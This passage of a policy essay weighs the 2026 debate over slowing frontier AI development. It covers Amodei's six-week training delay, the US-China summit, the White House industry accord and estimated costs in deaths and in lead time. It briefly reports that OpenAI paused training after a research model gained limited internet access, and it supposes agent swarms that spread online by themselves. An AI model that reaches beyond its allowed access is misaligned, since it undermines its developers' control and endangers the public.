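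The timing made matters worse. American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "malicious" efforts to distil American models, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

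In the first pause after the essay, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI gave this account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, and said that it now trains its leading models without live internet access. The 11-day pause was a response to a specific failure, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down as a precaution.

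President Xi visited Washington during that pause, from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results on AI: a dialogue about its risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes the summit as more pomp than substance and reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. An incident channel can stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, but it does not affect how fast anyone trains models.

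On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies volunteered to adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president welcomed the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, and wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

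On 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that institutions should change so that society can withstand AI's effects. Their position fits neither the call to slow down nor the call to win.

On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay, which was to last from November to January. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, no incident prompted it. Amodei also proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment.

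On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. The six companies were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors would therefore start work before the government had settled the minimum standards, unless it finished them early.

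### What the parties expect, want and stand to gain

The table compares the five main parties. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, represents the advocates of a halt. An asterisk marks an inference from a party's actions or position.

| Party | Forecast | Main values | Refuses to trade | Stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Grave danger may be 6 to 12 months away, but careful work can make the risk very small | Cures, growth, safety and a democratic lead | Letting authoritarian states build AI first | A successful share sale* |
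| Trump administration | The feared disasters won't happen | Winning | The lead over China* | Credit for growth and for beating a rival* |
| Beijing | Confrontation will disrupt AI governance | Open development under human control | Its right to develop AI* | Access to chips and time to catch up* |
| AI Futures Project | Making superintelligence safe will take many years | Survival | Knowingly building AI that could end humanity, unless a rival forces the issue* | Influence over policy* |
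| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | People and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects | Resilient institutions | Nothing obvious* | Standing, if events bear them out* |

Amodei qualified his refusal in November, adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, that ranks safety above national advantage, since an authoritarian state might build the technology first if Anthropic stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also reports Amodei's view that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

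Anthropic, Amodei's company, has commercial reasons both for and against supporting a slowdown. Karpf notes that it was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares, and a reputation for care may help it win investors and customers. A coordinated slowdown would also tend to preserve the current ranking of companies, which benefits the leaders. Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. But the Associated Press reported that AI stocks plunged after the calls for a slowdown, which a company about to sell shares would not want. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz, a critic who wants much stronger measures, replies that it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at its own expense.

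Trump has not said what he would accept in return for losing some of the lead. The September agreements give little indication, because neither the dialogue with China nor the voluntary accord obliges an American company to slow down. They show that he accepts safety measures when these seem to leave the lead intact. Winning votes is not an obvious motive for his position. Superville and Tang report that he kept supporting data centres while candidates from both parties distanced themselves from them, and most Americans in the September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly. He could still expect to benefit from economic growth or the industry's support.

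The Chinese government does acknowledge that AI is dangerous. Besides Xi's remark about human control, Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Chinese officials attacked the demand in Amodei's essay that their country stay behind. China might therefore accept a slowdown that came with access to chips, but that is a guess, and a government that wanted only to catch up would welcome the same offer.

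Advocates of a halt also make exceptions. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing to China. They therefore treat a Chinese victory as bad enough to justify some risk of catastrophe, but they seem to rule out taking that risk while an agreement is still possible.

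Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hoped that Chinese developers would reach the same conclusion and agree to slow down together. He gave up his job, so money is a poor explanation of his view. Campaigners gain attention and perhaps donations if the public becomes afraid, but that would be true whether or not the fear was justified.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, partly because of what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They argue that the timing of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They call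 society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Their position weakens the usual case on both sides. If a hospital needs three years to reorganise around a new model, getting the model six weeks earlier or later will make little difference to patients. A six-week delay will also do little for safety unless somebody uses the time to patch software or prepare for an emergency. This conclusion is an inference from their argument, not a judgement they made about Anthropic's delay. It also assumes that the dangers spread through society as gradually as the benefits, which need not be true of a swarm of agents that can spread over the internet by itself.

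### Disputes over forecasts

Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead of China, and both accept some guardrails. But Amodei thinks a catastrophic swarm could be possible within a year, while Trump thinks the things people warn about won't happen. This difference alone could explain their dispute. Suppose both men think a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the harm done by a slower pace, so that L is 100 and C is 1. If pacing cuts the risk by 3 percentage points, d × L is 3, which is more than C, and they should slow down. If it cuts the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, because there was hardly any danger in the first place, d × L is 0.1 and they should not.

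Trump may also think that slowing down is dangerous. Superville and Tang report him saying that winning would help address the risks. In that case d is negative, and even someone who cared enormously about safety would want to race. Whether an American victory would make AI safer is a factual question, but nobody can answer it before such a victory happens.

Amodei and Lifland's group both also fear losing to China, so their dispute over how long a slowdown must last is even more clearly about forecasts. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, the American lead may cover much of the time required. If the slowdown must last many years, a lead of a few months will not be enough, and only an agreement with China can provide the time.

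They also disagree about the method. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's rule requires officials to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment makes contested judgements unavoidable. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap would also restrict harmless research.

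Trump's forecast may partly stem from his wish to win. He also attributed the warnings to "negative forces", and Amodei's critics and *Global Times* question motives too. Such remarks don't show that any of them holds a sacred value, since most of the conditional opponents in Lim and Baron's study made similar accusations.

### Disputes over values

Better forecasts would not settle the argument between Amodei and Chinese officials. Even if both sides accepted his estimate of the danger and agreed that a joint slowdown would remove most of it, Amodei would still want the United States to restrict China's access to chips, and Chinese officials would still object to an arrangement that kept their country in second place.

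The results of the summit fit that account. The two countries agreed on a channel for contacting each other after an accident, which benefits both, whichever is ahead. They announced nothing that would preserve or change which country leads. But other explanations fit equally well. If Trump thought the danger was imaginary, he had no reason to propose a slowdown, and if neither government could verify the other's promise, both might have refused a slowdown that they wanted. The announced results do not show whether either president raised the idea.

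Even this conflict is partly about forecasts. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", which is a prediction about what the Chinese government would do with it. Someone might stop caring who was first if they came to expect China to use powerful AI much as a democracy would. But Amodei's stated objection is to authoritarian rule, so a more reassuring forecast probably wouldn't change his mind unless China's government also changed.

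### What the public record leaves open

Nobody outside the White House can tell whether Trump would slow American AI development if he believed Amodei's forecast. He has said that he wants to win and that the danger is exaggerated, and either reason alone could lead him to the same policy. To tell which matters more, one would have to see how he responded to a serious incident that he could not dismiss. If he then supported mandatory limits, his earlier policy had rested mainly on his belief that the danger was exaggerated. If he asked for more speed, he might value the lead more than safety, or he might still believe that winning was the best protection.

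Anthropic's motives are similarly hard to identify. It could have announced a six-week delay because it was sincerely worried or because it wanted to look responsible before selling shares. The delay was for "at least" six weeks, so what the company does in January will provide some evidence. If it has not met its new standard by then and waits longer while its rivals release better models, concern for its reputation becomes a less convincing explanation. If it starts on schedule, it may have met the standard or lowered it, and only evaluators with access to the company could tell which.

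Chinese officials rejected a proposal that asked China to accept restrictions on chips immediately and slow down eventually. We don't know how they would respond to a serious offer of equal limits with inspections on both sides, which Amodei did not make. The halt that Lifland's group proposes would test this because it would come before the negotiation. But if China kept developing AI during the halt, it would gain ground.

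### What six weeks buy and cost

During the six-week delay, Anthropic stopped only the pretraining of its next model and continued its other research. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low.

At 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, 340,000 people die in two days and 510,000 in three. Those are the most deaths the delay could cause if it postponed life-saving advances equally. The real number is almost certainly much smaller, for several reasons:

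- **AI would have to prevent every death.** The daily figure includes accidents, wars and diseases that nobody may be able to cure for decades. The full number applies only if AI would stop all of them as soon as it arrived.
- **Medicine has other bottlenecks.** A new treatment needs trials, approval, factories and doctors. If a trial takes four years and starts on a date that depends on funding or patients, getting the idea for the drug three days earlier may not save anyone.
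- **The estimate is about dangerous capabilities.** Nobody has shown that a delay to those would delay medical advances equally. Researchers can keep using existing models in the meantime, and other companies are still training new ones.

Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a fifth of all deaths, and that a postponement of two or three days would delay the benefits to patients by half that time. The postponement would then lead to between 34,000 and 51,000 deaths, a tenth of the maximum. The fifth and the half are invented, and nobody knows the true fractions. The maximum would rise if the postponement turned out to be longer.

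Lifland's group also modelled the waiting periods in Amodei's essay, and the same calculation can be applied to them. In each range, the shorter postponement is for AI that fully automates AI research, and the longer is for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median postponement | Deaths from all causes in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 0.34 to 0.51 million |
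| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | about 2 to 4 weeks | 2.4 to 4.8 million |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 to 5 months | 10 to 26 million |

The 14-day wait has a much larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies repeatedly. These figures assume that developers keep to the waiting periods for as long as AI is speeding up AI research, and the last row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has promised the 14-day wait only as an experiment. If the benefits of AI arrive when it can do most white-collar work, a rule that delays the dangers by months may delay cures by as much, so its supporters need to show a correspondingly larger gain in safety.

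A small reduction in the chance of extinction would be enough to justify the six-week delay. On the person-affecting view, someone who simply counts deaths should accept 510,000 deaths if the delay cuts the chance of extinction by at least about one in 16,000, and 340,000 if the cut is at least about one in 24,000. These are the maximum numbers of deaths, so the true requirement is lower. Bostrom's count of years of life could give a different answer, because it also depends on how long people would live after a successful launch.

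Two or three extra days are unlikely to produce that reduction by themselves. It would depend mainly on how well Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve alignment and security, since a better-aligned model would be safer whenever it arrived. Lifland's estimate covers only how long the danger is postponed, so judging the delay by that estimate alone would leave out the alignment and security work, which is its main purpose.

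The effect on national advantage depends on the same estimate of the delay. Using Raschka's figure of 93 days for the American lead, a full six-week stop by every American company would use up 45 per cent of it, while a slip of two or three days would use up only 2 or 3 per cent. Critics who say the delay is too short to improve safety cannot fairly say that it also gives China six weeks, unless they think a late release matters more to the race than to safety.

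Better security may also protect the lead. If thieves copied a model and China caught up at once, the United States would lose all 93 days. A delay that uses up two or three days of the lead therefore saves as much time as it loses, on average, if it cuts the chance of such a theft by 2 or 3 percentage points, before counting any other benefit. A delay that used up the full six weeks would have to cut that chance by 45 points, which is implausible unless theft was already very likely. This comparison overstates what thieves would gain, because a stolen model does not come with the chips and staff needed to build the next one.
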